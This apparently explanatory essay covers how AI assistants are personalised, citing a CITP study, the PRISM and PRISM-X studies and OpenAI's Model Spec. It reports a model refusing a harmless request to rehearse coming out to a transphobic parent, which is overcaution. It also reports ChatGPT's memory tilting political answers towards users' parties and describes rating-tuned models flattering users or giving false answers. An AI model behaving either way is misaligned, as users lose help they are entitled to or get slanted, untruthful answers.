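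The two methods differ in how much the user knows. If the woman who wants to quit has picked a blunt personality, she knows why the answer is blunt, but memory can change the answer without her asking for it. According to *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a report from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), ChatGPT draws on previous conversations even when users haven't asked it to remember anything. Even with memory switched off, the model often receives a user's full name and approximate location.

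People prefer personalisation methods that they control. After the PRISM-X experiment, participants rated six ways of personalising a model on usefulness, comfort and user control. Kirk and colleagues combined these ratings into an acceptability score from 0 to 100. Active methods, in which users state their preferences or rate answers, scored 74.2 on average. Passive methods, which infer preferences without asking, scored 52.5. People found it least acceptable for a model to use their physiological responses or psychological characteristics. Chat history, which memory features rely on, fell in the middle because people thought it was useful but felt it gave them less control.

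These participants had twice taken part in studies that paid them to rate answers, so they may have been unusually comfortable with rating. People may also approve of stating their preferences but never open the settings page, whereas memory works without any effort from them.

### What memory did to political answers

In the last days before the November 2026 US midterm elections, CITP tested how ChatGPT's memory affects its political answers. It recruited 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension used each person's own account to send questions such as where the Senate candidates stood on an issue or how tariffs had affected the country.

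The extension sent ChatGPT every question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. ChatGPT words its answers differently each time, and comparing the two answers without memory measured this variation. Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being told whether memory was on.

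With memory on, answers moved towards the participant's party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, or about 0.08 points on the seven-point scale by CITP's conversion. That is equivalent to one answer in twelve moving by one point. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant seems to come from what the answers emphasise, since the researchers found no substantial difference in sources or tone.

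The figures are preliminary, but the design is good. The study compared the answers each person got with memory on and off, so the difference can't come from Democrats and Republicans asking different questions. If the judges tend to see neutral answers as left-leaning, they should do so equally in both conditions, and the error should mostly cancel out. The study may understate the total effect of personalisation, because the model could still use a name or location when memory was off. An average this small could also hide large changes for a few users.

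A shift of this size is unlikely to change many votes by itself. It is still a problem, because the questions didn't call for a partisan answer and users can't easily notice the change. In PRISM, 18 per cent of participants objected to AI that takes sides or tries to influence them. We don't know whether CITP's participants liked the slanted answers better. If they did, training on their ratings could strengthen the slant.

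### One target or many

One argument for training towards several targets is that some people's wishes conflict. Some users want company from a model and others find it creepy when a model talks like a friend, so no single style will please both. Training on pooled preferences favours the larger group. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that this distributes the benefits of AI unfairly, and that companies exercise unaccountable power when they define appropriate behaviour for the whole world. OpenAI itself doubts that any one set of behaviours will ever suit everyone.

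It is less clear how much people would gain. In PRISM-X, tuning a model to each individual added little beyond pooled tuning, although the models were similar and the data were sparse. Differences in tone may be pleasant but not matter much to most people.

When a model refuses to help a user stalk an ex-partner, it protects someone outside the conversation. If users could choose a model without that restriction, those who wanted to do harm would choose it, so a safety rule of this kind works only if it applies to everyone. This is a good reason for all models to share such restrictions, though the argument doesn't apply to tone.

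A single target also makes a developer easier to hold to account. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the spec as a public reference point that people can use to understand and criticise the company's approach. Anyone can test the default model against the text. Once answers depend on each user's history, a test of the default no longer shows what people see. CITP had to recruit 160 volunteers and work through their accounts to detect a small slant, and few outside groups could do that for every topic and product.

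Expense is a weaker argument against personal models than it once was. Separate models for different groups are expensive to train and maintain, but the individual model in PRISM-X needed only a ten-token code for each person. Prompts describing users averaged 175 tokens with demographic information alone and 581 with a summary. Testing is the greater expense. Training a model to be warm can make it less accurate, so a developer can't assume that each personality is as reliable as the default. Four traits with five settings each produce 625 combinations, too many to check by hand.

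Almost half of PRISM's participants asked for truthfulness, but they meant different things by it. Some wanted sources or expert consensus, some wanted every side of an argument, and a few wanted unpopular claims that they thought others were suppressing. A model can cite more sources or present more views for users who want them, but it can't adapt its conclusions to each user's beliefs and still be truthful. In one PRISM conversation, a user asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and regarded the correct answers as propaganda, so a model tuned to his ratings would learn to give him false answers.

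Users' ratings are a poor guide to accuracy even when the users have no such convictions. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale examined 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 responses that made factual claims, 9 of which contained at least one error. In two cases the user picked the answer with the most mistakes. The sample is small and the models date from 2023, but users probably still have trouble spotting errors.

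### Fixed limits and adjustable behaviour

Most of these arguments concern different parts of a model's behaviour, which makes it attractive for the developer to fix some limits for everyone and let users adjust the rest. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite an earlier proposal of this kind, "personalisation within bounds", which lets people adapt a model as long as it doesn't break certain community rules or values.

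OpenAI's Model Spec has roughly this structure. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists the spec's order of authority as platform rules, then developer instructions, then user instructions, then guidelines. A user can therefore override a guideline but not a platform rule, such as the ban on helping with targeted political manipulation.

The woman who wants to quit could adjust the model's bluntness, its warmth and the length of its answers. She could ask for sympathy and no advice, or for a firm recommendation. Whatever she chose, the model would give her the same information about her notice period and would still refuse to help her forge a reference.

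Flattery falls between the two. If she asks for encouragement, the model can leave out criticism she doesn't want to hear. But if she asks whether she can afford to leave, and her savings would last three weeks, an encouraging yes is false. A sensible rule would let her choose how the model tells her something, and often whether it raises a subject, but not whether its answer to a direct question is true.

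The arrangement doesn't resolve disagreement about the limits. Some PRISM participants wanted a model that never refuses to discuss a topic, and others wanted one that never recommends anything unfair or illegal. If the restriction has to apply to everyone, no setting can satisfy both groups. Someone has to decide, by a voting rule or some other procedure, and at present it is mostly the developer. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt changes based on public input the higher they are in the order of authority, especially at the level of platform rules, which users can't change.

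OpenAI's reason is that participants in its study ranked answers to individual prompts and didn't have to consider wider effects on society. Someone who is happy to receive a tailored political message may not think about what happens when a campaign sends millions of them. But limits that a company sets alone can be too broad. One PRISM participant said they were frustrated when a model refused to help them rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent. The request required hostile language but threatened nobody, so a limit based on who could be hurt, rather than on offensive words, would have allowed it.

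The choice of default also matters when users can change it, if few of them do. Suppose 60 per cent of users want a warm model and 40 per cent want a blunt one, the default is warm, and one user in ten ever changes a setting. Then 36 per cent of users have the wrong model, compared with 40 per cent if there were no setting.

Asking users what they want during the conversation could reach more people than a settings page does. The model might ask the woman whether she wants help deciding or just wants to talk about her week. She would only have to give one short reply, and the model would need no record of her past conversations. This would work even if she wanted sympathy one day and advice the next. Several PRISM participants asked for a model that asks users questions so it can adapt to them. Being asked before every simple request, such as one for a recipe, would soon become tiresome,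 so the developer would still need a default for ordinary requests.
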